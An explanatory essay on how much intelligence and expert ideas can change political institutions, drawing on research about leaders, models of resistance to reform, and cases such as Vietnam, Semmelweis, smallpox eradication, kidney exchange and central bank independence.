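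In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) used data on more than 1,000 national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Because a weak economy can lead voters to remove a leader, they reduced the problem of reverse causation by examining changes of leader that were largely a matter of chance, such as deaths in office from illness. They found that more educated leaders produced faster economic growth, and that growth tended to fall when a country lost a highly educated leader.

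Carnes and Lupu (2016), in *What Good Is a College Degree?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They also compared national leaders, and they added data from close elections to the US House of Representatives and from Brazilian towns that the government had randomly selected for corruption audits. Politicians with degrees did not govern more prosperous countries, pass more bills or do better in elections, and they were no less likely to be corrupt. On most measures they did about as well as politicians without degrees, or worse.

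The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured education differently. Besley and his co-authors paid particular attention to postgraduate study, while Carnes and Lupu looked at whether leaders had a college degree. Leaders rarely die in office, so estimates based on their deaths are imprecise. Although the timing of a death is close to random, educated leaders may still differ from others in class, party or the advisers they know. The evidence gives little reason to expect much from a leader's education alone.

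Sweden has much better data on ability itself. For decades, nearly all young Swedish men took intelligence tests at conscription, and a psychologist interviewed them and scored their capacity for leadership. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó et al., 2017) linked these scores to later political careers. Politicians scored higher on both measures than the population they represented, and higher than their own brothers. Mayors and members of parliament scored higher than ordinary local councillors. Still, the mix of social classes politicians came from was roughly the same as in the population.

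This shows that politics can attract able people, and that a democracy does not have to choose between able politicians and representative ones. It is much weaker evidence that ability improves government, because Dal Bó and colleagues studied who gets into office, and voters may simply like the way intelligent candidates speak. Sweden also has strong parties that choose the candidates and courts that restrain politicians, which may help explain why it has both able politicians and good government.

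### How people rate intelligent leaders

Much of the research on leadership relies on ratings by colleagues. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) compared the IQ scores of 379 middle managers with their colleagues' descriptions of how they led. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. People may find very intelligent leaders harder to understand, or think their solutions are too complicated.

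An earlier theory by Simonton predicted that leaders would be rated highest when their IQ was about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 points, above the average of the people they led. A group with an average IQ of 100 would therefore give its highest ratings to a leader with an IQ of about 118. If everyone gained 15 points, the best-rated leader would have an IQ of about 133. Even if it is right, the theory implies only that a leader can be too far ahead of a particular group, not that intelligence becomes harmful above a fixed level. The study had few managers with IQs far above 120, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

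People's ratings of a leader can differ from the leader's results. Employees might, for example, give a poor rating to a manager who explains things badly but chooses the right factory to close. In politics the two can differ for years, because voters may judge a reform long before its effects appear. *Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004), a meta-analysis, reported a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, before an adjustment for restricted range, and found similar correlations for ratings and for objective measures of performance. This supports the weak claim, but a correlation of 0.21 means that intelligence accounts for only about 4% of the variance in leadership. Most of the leaders studied also ran teams or firms, whose members usually cannot vote against them.

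### Keynes and American bargaining power

Biographies add details that these statistics lack about how able people succeeded or failed. But people remember brilliant leaders' failures because they are surprising, so a list of them is not evidence of how often such leaders fail, or of whether less intelligent ones would have done better. A single case can still be evidence against the strong claim, and it can show what else the leader needed.

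John Maynard Keynes was probably the most influential economist of the twentieth century. During the Second World War he designed a new international payments system for the British government. Before the war, countries that imported more than they exported had to cut spending or devalue, while countries with surpluses could accumulate gold. Keynes thought this pushed the whole world towards unemployment. He proposed an International Clearing Union, a bank for central banks with its own currency, the bancor, which would press both deficit and surplus countries to reduce their imbalances.

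Each country would have a quota based on its trade before the war. Whether its balance was a debt or a surplus, it would pay 1% a year on the part above a quarter of its quota, and another 1% on the part above half. A country with a quota of 1,000 bancor and a debt or surplus of 600 would pay 1% of 350 plus 1% of 100, or 4.5 bancor a year.

The United States expected to have the largest surplus, and it did not want to give other countries almost unlimited credit to buy its goods. It also held most of the world's monetary gold, while Britain depended on American aid to keep fighting. The American negotiator, Harry Dexter White, had a rival plan for a smaller fund with fixed contributions. By April 1944, three months before the Bretton Woods conference, British and American experts had agreed on a joint statement that mostly followed White's plan. At the conference, White ran the commission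 on the new International Monetary Fund and put Keynes in charge of the one on the World Bank.

The Fund began with about $8.8 billion, of which the United States contributed $2.75 billion. The Americans had enough votes to block any change in the quotas. According to a joking verse from the Anglo-American talks, the Americans "have the money bags / But we have all the brains". In 1945 Keynes went to Washington hoping for a gift of about $5 billion and came back with a loan of $3.75 billion at 2% interest. One condition was that Britain let holders of sterling exchange it freely for dollars. Britain did so in July 1947 and had to stop after five weeks because it was running out of dollars.

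Keynes partly succeeded, and a less able negotiator might have got less. The final agreement allowed capital controls and changes in exchange rates, both of which he wanted. It also included a clause that let other countries restrict trade with a country whose currency had become scarce, though the Fund never used it.

Still, this case is good evidence against the strong claim, because the obstacle is easy to identify. White was an able economist who understood the British plan well, and he opposed it because his country would have had to pay for it. A cleverer argument could not have changed the fact that the United States held the gold. From 1948 the United States did give Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, and a defender of the strong claim might argue that wiser Americans would have accepted more of the cost at once. But Congress approved that money largely out of fear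 of the Soviet Union, which was still an ally in 1944.

### McNamara and the measurement of a war

Robert McNamara taught at Harvard Business School, applied statistics to bombing operations in the Second World War and became president of the Ford Motor Company. As US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, he made the armed services compare the costs and expected results of rival weapons, instead of letting each service buy what it preferred. Governments still use versions of his budgeting system.

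American troops in Vietnam often took an area and then left it, so the front line was not a useful measure of progress. The army and McNamara's department instead relied on numbers such as bombing missions, captured weapons and, above all, enemy dead. American commanders wanted to reach a "crossover point", at which their forces would kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them.

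The method depended on accurate counts, but officers who reported more enemy dead were more likely to be promoted. Suppose the enemy loses 100 soldiers a month and recruits 120, so its army grows by 20. If American units report 150 dead, headquarters will conclude that the enemy army is shrinking by 30. Better arithmetic at headquarters would not correct the error. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61% of those who replied said that the body counts were often inflated.

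Even accurate counts would have been the wrong measure of progress. The plan depended on North Vietnam giving up once its losses were high enough, but its leaders were willing to accept far higher losses than the Americans expected. In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), McNamara wrote that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong". He blamed, among other things, their ignorance of Vietnamese history and their failure to appreciate the strength of nationalism.

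Alain Enthoven's systems analysis office, which worked for Robert McNamara, studied records of the fighting in Vietnam and concluded that the enemy usually chose when and where to fight. The enemy could therefore limit its losses by fighting less, so sending more American troops would not exhaust it. This correct and important finding came from the same kind of analysis that people blame for the failure in Vietnam. It complicates the common use of McNamara as proof that quantitative thinking fails in politics. The generals running the war did not work for Enthoven and were free to ignore the finding.

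McNamara had lost confidence in the strategy well before he left office. On 1 November 1967 he sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that recommended ending the bombing of North Vietnam and sending no more troops. Johnson rejected the advice, and later that month he announced that McNamara would leave to run the World Bank. American troop numbers in Vietnam kept rising until April 1969.

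## Why institutions resist improvements that are already known

President Johnson could overrule McNamara without anyone else's consent, but most reforms need the consent of many people, and they can fail even when those people understand the case for them. Institutional inertia is the persistence of rules and practices after people know of a better alternative. Economists usually count a reform as an improvement if its total gains exceed its total losses, so that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. In practice the winners often don't compensate the losers, which explains much of the resistance.

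### Small groups with much to lose

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained how a small group can defeat a much larger one. Suppose a sugar tariff brings ten producers $10 million each and costs 50 million households $3 each. Abolishing it would save the households $150 million and cost the producers $100 million. A single producer would profit even if it paid for a whole $4 million campaign to keep the tariff. A household that writes to its representative can save at most $3, and it will save the same $3 if it does nothing and other people's letters succeed. Each household therefore leaves the letter-writing to others, as in any social dilemma.

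More intelligence would not change this calculation much. A letter with a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the matter is worth $0.000003 to the household that sends it, however intelligent its members are. Better tools could make it cheaper to organise the households, but the producers could use them too.

Olson thought large groups usually need compulsion or some benefit that only members receive, such as the insurance a trade union offers, to get people to contribute. Intelligence helps somewhat, because devising a good benefit takes ingenuity. His theory doesn't easily explain why millions of people vote or give money to environmental groups when they personally gain almost nothing. Some people act from conviction, and a large group can sometimes win because of them.

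### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body whose consent is needed to change a policy, such as a president, a second chamber or a party in a coalition. Suppose three parties must all agree to change a tax rate. They want rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and each prefers whichever rate is closer to its own. If the present rate is 50%, all three would prefer any rate between 30% and 50%. If the present rate is 35%, one party will accept only an increase and the other two only a cut, so the rate stays where it is.

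Any rate from 20% to 40% is stuck in the same way. A fourth party that wanted 25% would make no difference, but one that wanted 10% would extend the deadlock to rates as low as 10%. The distance between veto players' positions can therefore matter more than their number. Tsebelis found that Western European governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer important labour laws between 1981 and 1991.

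Intelligence can help if a party has its facts wrong. The party that wants 40% might believe that a lower rate could not pay for hospitals. A good forecast might persuade it that 30% is enough, and all three parties would then accept a cut from 35%. An able negotiator might also find a trade, such as a lower tax in return for a new railway. Extra intelligence could be very useful for finding such trades among thousands of possible packages. It is less useful if a party's voters elected it to refuse a deal, and a cleverer party may hold out for more in return.

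### Path dependence

Douglass North and the political scientist Paul Pierson stressed path dependence, in which early choices make it harder to change course later. People learn the existing rules, invest in skills and equipment that suit them, and expect everyone else to follow them. Pierson argued that this is a bigger problem in politics than in markets, because no rival firm can offer citizens a better tax code and politicians may leave office before a slow reform produces benefits.

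For example, suppose 100 offices exchange records using an old computer system. The system is worth 10 to each office, plus 0.1 for every office that uses it, so each office gets 20. A better system is worth 14, plus 0.1 for every office that uses it. An office that switches alone gets only 14.1, but if all of them switch, each gets 24.

Each office would gain 4, minus the cost of switching. If switching costs 3, the offices should switch together, and their only difficulty is coordination, which a trusted announcement of a date might solve. In the stag hunt, players with lower test scores coordinated as well as those with higher ones. If switching costs 5, the offices should keep the old system even though everyone knows it is worse, a choice that someone who compared only the quality of the two systems would mistake for stupidity.

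An invention that cut the cost from 5 to 3, such as software for converting old records, would make the change worthwhile. Other switching costs are harder to reduce through invention. Pierson's best-known example is pensions. In many countries, workers' contributions pay the pensions of people who have already retired. If each generation began to save for itself instead, workers during the transition would have to pay for both their parents' pensions and their own. The government could borrow the money, but later taxpayers would have to repay it.

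### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even when a reform creates more than it destroys, the losers may block it because they can't enforce a promise of compensation. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient deal, whoever has the legal rights at the start. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu explained that this fails in politics because a government can break its own promises, and there is usually no higher authority to make it keep them.

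Rulers may block a change that could make everyone richer if it threatens their power. Suppose landowners control the government and take 40 out of a national income of 100. Factories would raise the total to 150. The townspeople offer the landowners 50 a year to allow the factories, which would leave 100 for everyone else instead of 60. But factories also bring workers together in cities, where they can organise, and the landowners would probably lose control of the government. The new rulers would have no reason to keep paying 50 and might pay only 20. The landowners foresee this, so they block the factories and keep their 40. Acemoglu and James Robinson give a similar explanation for why the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted industrialisation in the nineteenth century.

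Greater intelligence could make this obstacle worse. The townspeople may sincerely intend to pay, but they cannot prove it. Intelligent landowners refuse the offer because they understand what would follow, whereas short-sighted ones might have accepted it.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, tested this explanation. Players reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them required transferring political power. This suggests that the difficulty is enforcing commitments. The experiment offers less guidance on how to solve that problem, because researchers can guarantee in a laboratory that players keep their commitments.

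Reformers can sometimes design a substitute for enforcement. They can pay in advance, or they can leave enough power with the provinces to discourage a new national majority from breaking its word, as negotiators did in South Africa before the 1994 election. Such designs take a great deal of thought, and they also need something outside the agreement to give it force, such as money already available or a province with real powers.

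### Voters who don't know whether they will gain

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* that voters may reject a reform that would benefit most of them, even if they all reason correctly and know its total effects. In a simple example Rodrik gave later, a reform gives 51 of 100 voters $5 each and costs the other 49 $1 each, for a net gain of $206. If all the voters knew whether they would gain or lose, it would pass 51 to 49.

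Now suppose that 49 voters know they will gain. The other 51 know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, perhaps because nobody can tell whose skills will suit the new jobs. Each of these 51 voters expects

(2 × $5 − 49 × $1)/51 = −$39/51 ≈ −$0.76

They all vote against the reform, and it fails by 51 votes to 49.

Better prediction would give the reform a majority if it identified the two unknown winners. Even a rough forecast might be enough. If it narrowed the two winners down to a group of ten, each of the ten would expect to gain (2 × $5 − 8 × $1)/10 = $0.20. The reform would then pass by 59 to 41, though eight of the people who voted for it would lose money.

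A promise of compensation would work less well because the 51 winners would be a majority after the reform and could vote to cancel the payments. This is another commitment problem. The 49 certain winners could instead pay the others $0.80 each in advance, at a cost of about $0.83 per certain winner. But in a secret ballot, people could take the money and still vote no, unless a single law enacted both the payment and the reform.

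Better prediction can also defeat a good reform. Another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, scaled up to 100 voters, has 30 winners who gain $30 each and 70 losers who lose $6.70 each. Only ten of the winners know that they will gain. Each of the other 90 voters expects

(20 × $30 − 70 × $6.70)/90 ≈ $1.46

All 100 vote for the reform, which produces a net gain of $431. An accurate forecast would have shown 70 of them that they would lose, and they would have voted the reform down. In examples like these, accurate prediction helps a reform pass if the winners are a majority and hurts its chances if they are a minority, however large the total benefit.

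Uncertainty also favours existing rules over time. Voters who adopt a reform find out who gains from it and can repeal it if most of them don't, but those who reject it learn nothing new, so they have no reason to change their minds. In a model in *Public Opinion and the Dynamics of Reform*, even a reform's early success can lead to a political impasse. But Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, pointed out that people respond to a reform by moving into the kinds of work that benefit from it. They may then vote to keep a reform they would have rejected had they known everything beforehand.

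Fernandez and Rodrik say their model fits the history of trade reform in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments opened these economies against the wishes of business, and business later became the strongest defender of the new policy. The pattern does fit the model, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that the firms ruined by foreign competition were no longer there to object. These are also the leading examples of trade reform, so they are weak evidence of how often an unpopular reform becomes popular.

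Sometimes the missing information is about the other side. Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen (1991) modeled two groups that both suffer from high inflation but disagree about who should pay the taxes needed to stop it. Whoever gives in first will pay more, and neither group knows how much the other is suffering, so both wait. If they knew which group would eventually give in, that group would do better to concede at once, so better information would remove almost all of this kind of delay.

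All these models assume that voters reason well. Bryan Caplan, in *Rodrik and Economic Policy Reform*, criticises Rodrik for refusing to consider that voters know little economics and systematically underestimate how much reforms would help them. Caplan and Stephen Miller found in 2010 that Americans who scored higher on a short vocabulary test held views closer to those of economists. If Caplan is right, a more intelligent public would support more of the reforms that economists recommend. Rodrik replies that people should learn from costly mistakes, but Turkey went through four cycles of boom and bust in four decades. Probably the models explain resistance to some reforms and voters' misunderstanding of economics explains resistance to others. The sugar producers, for example, would still support their tariff if they were taught economics.

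### Semmelweis and handwashing

Resistance is more surprising among scientists and doctors, whose training and work should make them responsive to evidence. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. The day a woman arrived determined which clinic she went to, so the patients were probably similar. Many more women died in the doctors' clinic, mostly of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth.

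| Period | Deaths in the doctors' clinic | Deaths in the midwives' clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–1846 | 1,989 of 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 of 17,791 (3.9%) |
| 1848, after handwashing began | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

If the doctors' clinic had had the midwives' death rate from 1841 to 1846, about 1,200 fewer women would have died there.

Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant in the doctors' clinic, found the likely reason in 1847. A colleague had died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same signs as the dead women's. Doctors and students often went straight from autopsies to deliveries, while midwives did no autopsies. In May, Semmelweis made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The monthly death rate fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June.

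The hospital nevertheless did not renew his post in 1849, and most doctors elsewhere ignored or rejected his theory. In the popular version of the story, they could not bear to admit that they had been killing their patients. Some probably couldn't, but historians have found other reasons:

- Semmelweis did not publish a full account until 1861. Until then most doctors relied on reports by his friends, and many thought he blamed only matter from corpses. They could point to outbreaks in hospitals where the staff did no autopsies.
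- He could not say what the harmful matter was, because doctors did not yet accept that germs cause disease. The historian K. Codell Carter stresses that Semmelweis also came to insist on a single cause for every case, when most doctors believed that a disease could have many.
- His superior, Johann Klein, credited a new ventilation system. Klein was a conservative, Semmelweis's supporters were reformers, and the revolution of 1848 had made relations between the two camps worse.
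- He wrote open letters calling his opponents murderers. The surgeon Sherwin Nuland, in *The Doctors' Plague* (2003), blames much of the failure on Semmelweis's own behaviour.

Better reasoning would have helped. Doctors with a good grasp of statistics would have seen that chance could hardly explain such a fall in deaths, and they could easily have tried handwashing in their own hospitals. Semmelweis might also have published clear tables in 1847. But his opponents included some of Europe's leading physicians, so ordinary professional ability was not enough. Tact and a willingness to write up his results would also have helped Semmelweis, and intelligence tests don't measure either.

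### What happens after a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and about 41% died suddenly.

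The researchers used an algorithm that groups articles by their keywords, titles and abstracts to find the small fields in which each scientist had worked. They compared these with similar fields whose stars had not died. This is better than only comparing a field before and after a death, because fields rise and decline anyway.

After a star scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and other people published more. Azoulay and colleagues (2015 working paper) estimated that non-collaborators' output in the field rose by 8.6% on average. The extra articles came mainly from newcomers to the field rather than the star's established rivals. These articles drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to be highly cited.

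Outsiders apparently stayed away because they did not want to challenge a star scientist, rather than because the star controlled grants or journals. Most newcomers entered after the deaths of especially accomplished stars. Fewer entered where the field was close-knit or where the star's collaborators held positions with influence over funding or publication.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded in the working paper that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The evidence that stars deter outsiders is fairly good, but it is less certain that science would be better off if they retired earlier. Citations measure attention as well as quality, and when a star dies, the field also loses whatever that scientist would have discovered. The results may not apply to subjects with very small or very large research teams, such as pure mathematics or particle physics. Planck's claim was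 closer to the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas, and earlier studies found little evidence for that.

If outsiders stay out of a field because a star researcher is far ahead of them, raising everyone's ability equally would not narrow the gap. Greater ability might help people recognise a good idea from an unknown researcher, but only if that researcher enters the field.

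### The case for leaving rules alone

So far we have assumed that the new rule is better. Real reformers have to judge whether it is, and an old rule may work for reasons nobody has written down. In the 1970s, Indonesian officials urged rice farmers in Bali to plant new varieties as often as they could. Until then, the farmers had followed schedules they agreed with their neighbours at water temples. When they abandoned these schedules, pests spread from field to field and destroyed much of the crop.

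The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer later built a computer model of farms along two Balinese rivers. Pests starve when neighbours leave their fields empty at the same time, but farmers run short of water when too many plant at once. Schedules like those of the temples came close to the best balance between pest control and water use. The officials, who were not stupid, had treated the schedules as a religious custom with no practical use.

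This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that intelligence is useless, because Lansing and Kremer used careful analysis to discover what the schedules did. A rule's age doesn't prove its value either, because rules also survive when they suit people who can block any change, as the landowners' rules did. Long survival is better evidence in a case like Bali's, where the farmers who followed the schedules would have suffered if the schedules had failed.

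Stable rules also let people plan. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and earns $20 million a year for as long as the present rules last. If there is a 10% chance each year that a new rule will close it before it earns that year's money, its expected earnings are $20 million × 0.9/0.1 = $180 million, ignoring interest. At a 20% chance they are $20 million × 0.8/0.2 = $80 million, which is less than the factory costs, so nobody will build it. A government that adopted every improvement as soon as someone thought of it could therefore make the country poorer, even if each change was sensible by itself.

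Veto players contribute to this stability and can make promises more believable. North and Barry Weingast argued that lenders trusted the English Crown more after 1688 because Parliament could stop it from breaking its word. The government's borrowing rate fell from about 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% by the 1730s, although better tax collection and banking probably also helped. A reformer who removes veto players to pass one good law may make every later promise harder to believe.

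### How far intelligence can help

Intelligence helps most where people resist a reform because they lack information or haven't thought of a better arrangement. The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Obstacle | How far intelligence can help | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Each side is waiting for the other to give in | Far, if it shows who will have to concede | A painless way to pay the bill |
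| Voters don't know whether they will gain | Far if most would gain, but it does harm if most would lose | A majority for a reform that benefits a minority |
| An old rule has a use that reformers don't see | Far, if they study or test the rule before changing it | Time to learn from slow results |
| Switching is costly or needs coordination | Partly, by making the change cheaper | Someone willing to bear the remaining cost |
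| Veto players disagree | Partly, by correcting errors and finding trades | Agreement between opposed aims |
| Experts reject or avoid a new idea | Partly, by improving how they judge evidence | Tact, or a willingness to challenge a leader |
| A small group has much to lose | Little, because free riding is not an error | A reason for each person to contribute |
| Nobody can enforce a promise | Little, and foresight may harden resistance | An authority or hostage that gives the promise force |

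## Cases in which better ideas changed institutions

Some reforms get past these obstacles, and in a few of them an expert's idea clearly helped. The best examples for an optimist include smallpox eradication, kidney exchange and independent central banks. Amodei treats disease eradication as a precedent for what AI could do. By contrast, governments have only partly adopted carbon pricing, even though economists widely agree on it.

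### Smallpox eradication

Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that an injection of cowpox protected people from smallpox. Yet in 1967 there were still 10 to 15 million cases and about 2 million deaths (Rosenberg, Ahmad and Weintraub, 2022, *Eradicating Smallpox*).

The World Health Organization (WHO) at first wanted every country to vaccinate at least 80% of its people against smallpox. In a population without immunity, each patient would infect about 3.5 to 6 others. If that number is R, the disease should die out once more than 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, which gives a threshold between 71% and 83%. But this assumes that people mix evenly. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) describes a survey of Central Java, where over 95% of 23 million people had been vaccinated by 1969. The province still had more than 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the 5%, over a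 million people, whom vaccinators had missed.

In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, faced a smallpox outbreak with very little vaccine. As a student he had fought forest fires by separating the fuel from the flames. His team looked for cases and vaccinated the people in and around each infected household, and the outbreak faded within weeks. Lane (2006), in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*, reports that the method later stopped transmission across the region in five months, with only 750,000 of its 12 million people vaccinated.

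Smallpox suited this approach unusually well. Patients had an obvious rash, rarely infected anyone before they looked ill, and mostly infected people who spent a long time close to them. Vaccination within about three days of contact could still prevent the disease.

The strategy did not come from one man's insight alone. Lane notes that another doctor, C. W. Dixon, had stopped an outbreak in Libya in much the same way shortly after the Second World War. The WHO's 1966 plan also included finding and containing outbreaks, but Foege (2011) explains in *House on Fire* that this was supposed to follow mass vaccination. The campaign in Nigeria showed that containment could come first.

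The WHO's member states had to approve the budget for smallpox eradication, and did so in 1966 by 60 votes, two more than needed. Each country then had to accept the change of method, and India almost rejected it. In 1974, house-to-house searches in the state of Bihar uncovered many unreported cases. The state's health minister concluded that the new method was making things worse and was ready to go back to mass vaccination. At a meeting, an Indian doctor pointed out that when a hut is on fire, villagers pour water on that hut, not on all the huts. The minister gave the programme "one more month". India had its last case in 1975, and the last natural case anywhere was in Somalia in October 1977, almost 11 years after Foege's improvisation.

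The campaign also needed money and equipment. It cost about $23 million a year, and the Center for Global Development estimates that the affected countries paid about two thirds of this. Donors had a selfish reason to pay the rest, because the United States was spending around $140 million a year to keep smallpox out, more than nine times what it contributed to the whole programme in West and Central Africa.

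Another problem was that most of the vaccine in use in 1967 was substandard. D. A. Henderson, who ran the global campaign, considered a reliable vaccine that survived tropical heat "even more critical" than the new method. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) points out that Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi got rid of the disease before they could set up containment programmes.

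Henderson also attributed success to "perhaps 10% technical skill and 90% organization and leadership". Those figures are a manager's guess, and organising 150,000 searchers took intelligence too, but it also required wages, jeeps and sometimes force. Cohen quotes a doctor who worked in Bangladesh and recalled breaking down doors to vaccinate people.

### Kidney exchange

Most people can live with one healthy kidney, so a patient whose kidneys have failed can receive one from a relative or friend. Often the willing donor has the wrong blood type. Two such pairs can sometimes help each other:

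| Patient | Patient's blood type | Willing donor | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | A | Her husband | B |
| David | B | His sister | A |

Maria's body would reject her husband's kidney, and David's would reject his sister's. If the husband gives to David and the sister gives to Maria, both patients get a kidney that matches their blood type, and each donor still gives up only one. (Doctors also have to check for antibodies that would attack the new kidney.)

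The surgeon Felix Rapaport proposed kidney exchanges between patient-donor pairs in 1986, and a few American hospitals had begun doing them by the time economists took an interest. In *Kidney Exchange*, Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2004) worked out how to organise them on a larger scale. Ten pairs at one hospital can form only 45 combinations of two pairs, while 100 pairs from ten hospitals can form 4,950. Most combinations won't work medically, so a larger pool gives each patient a much better chance of a match.

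Roth, Sönmez and Ünver then talked to transplant surgeons in New England and adapted their design. *Pairwise Kidney Exchange* reports that exchanges would probably start with just two pairs because these were easier to arrange. Nobody can force a donor to go through with an operation, so if the operations took place on different days, a donor could back out after his wife had received her kidney. Surgeons therefore operated on everyone at once, which took four operating rooms for two pairs and six for three.

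Kidney exchanges were usually carried out simultaneously because nobody could enforce a donor's promise to give a kidney later. In 2007 the surgeon Michael Rees and his colleagues largely got around this problem by starting a chain with a donor who wanted nothing in return, so that every pair received a kidney before giving one. If somebody backed out, the next pair would be disappointed but would still have its own donor to offer in another exchange.

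The exchanges also had a legal problem. Sönmez and Ünver (2011), in *Market Design for Kidney Exchange*, explain that a 1984 law made it illegal to buy or sell a kidney in the United States. The law forbade giving an organ for "valuable consideration", and some hospitals feared that another kidney might count. In December 2007, Congress stated that paired donation was legal, 21 years after Rapaport's proposal but only about three years after the economists published their design.

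American hospitals now carry out roughly 1,000 exchange transplants a year, about a sixth of their transplants from living donors, but around 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney. Hospitals often match their easiest pairs themselves and send only the difficult ones to a national pool. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fixing such problems could increase the number of exchange transplants by 30% to 63%. The mathematics of matching was already well understood by then, so the remaining problem was mostly hospitals' incentives to take part.

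### Central bank independence

Central banks influence inflation by setting interest rates. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government that controls interest rates may produce inflation that nobody wants. Surprise inflation can create jobs for a while, because firms' prices rise faster than the wages they have already agreed to pay. But if workers expect the inflation, they ask for higher wages in advance, and the extra jobs never appear.

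In 1983 Robert Barro and David Gordon put the argument into a simple model. Suppose a government's score is

4 × (actual inflation − expected inflation) − ½ × (actual inflation)²

Whatever people expect, the government gets its best score by choosing 4% inflation.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Government's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | 8 |
| 4% | 4% | −8 |
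| 4% | 0% | −16 |

A government that promises 0% inflation is tempted to break its promise, which would give it a score of 8. People foresee this and expect 4%, so the government ends up with a score of −8. It can't easily fix this by suddenly choosing 0%, because wages would already be too high and unemployment would rise. But if it hands the decision to a central bank that cares only about inflation, people can believe the promise of 0%, and everyone is better off.

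Few people had to agree to this reform. In Britain the finance minister, Gordon Brown, announced it on 6 May 1997, five days after his party won an election, and Parliament passed the law the following year. Interest rates on long-term government debt fell the day he announced it, so he could show a benefit almost at once.

Before 1980, only five central banks had much independence, according to *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (2024). Independence became common from the late 1980s, roughly a decade after Kydland and Prescott's paper. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) counts 370 central bank reforms in 155 countries between 1923 and 2023 and finds a continuing trend towards independence.

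It is hard to say how much the theory contributed to this. West Germany's central bank was independent long before 1977, and other countries could simply see that Germany had low inflation. Romelli, in *The political economy of reforms in central bank design*, finds that countries also reformed their central banks when their neighbours did, in response to high inflation, and when they borrowed from the International Monetary Fund.

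Economists disagree about how much central bank independence lowered inflation. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. But a public that hates inflation may insist on both an independent bank and stable prices, in which case independence isn't the main cause of low inflation. Japan had low inflation in the 1980s although its central bank was legally subordinate to the government. Inflation also fell in many countries at once in the 1990s, partly for reasons they shared.

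Central bank independence also has several components. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* attributes most of the link in rich countries to one of them, apparently limits on lending directly to the government. Another component had a negligible effect. Independence probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the other changes that came with it.

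A central bank may also be less independent in practice than in law. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* notes that governments in many countries have dismissed governors before their terms ended. President Erdoğan of Turkey removed three between July 2019 and March 2021, and inflation there passed 80% in 2022. A government that can grant independence can usually take it away, so the reform makes a government's promise harder to break but does not guarantee that it will be kept.

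### Carbon pricing

Economists have had the basic idea of a carbon price since 1920, when Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm other people. Suppose one factory can avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide for $10 and another only for $60. If the government orders each to cut one tonne, the total cost is $70. If it instead charges $21 for each tonne emitted, the second factory pays the charge, and the first cuts its emissions as long as avoiding another tonne costs less than $21. The first factory might then make the same two-tonne cut for about $20, and officials don't need to know either factory's costs.

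More than 3,500 American economists, including over two dozen Nobel laureates, signed a statement in 2019 in favour of a carbon tax, but the United States still has no national one. Carbon pricing has advanced in other countries, though, so Fukuyama's remark that the idea has made no progress is too gloomy. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and trading schemes, which cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and raised more than $107 billion in 2025. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, about double the price a decade ago.

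Carbon prices are low compared with the damage from emissions. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the harm from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. The prices also cover emissions unevenly. In 2025 S&P Global reported that they applied to around half of emissions from power and industry and to none from agriculture.

Governments can also abolish carbon prices. Australia introduced one in 2012 and repealed it in 2014. Canada ended its consumer fuel charge in April 2025, which was the main reason carbon tax revenue worldwide fell 20% that year, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

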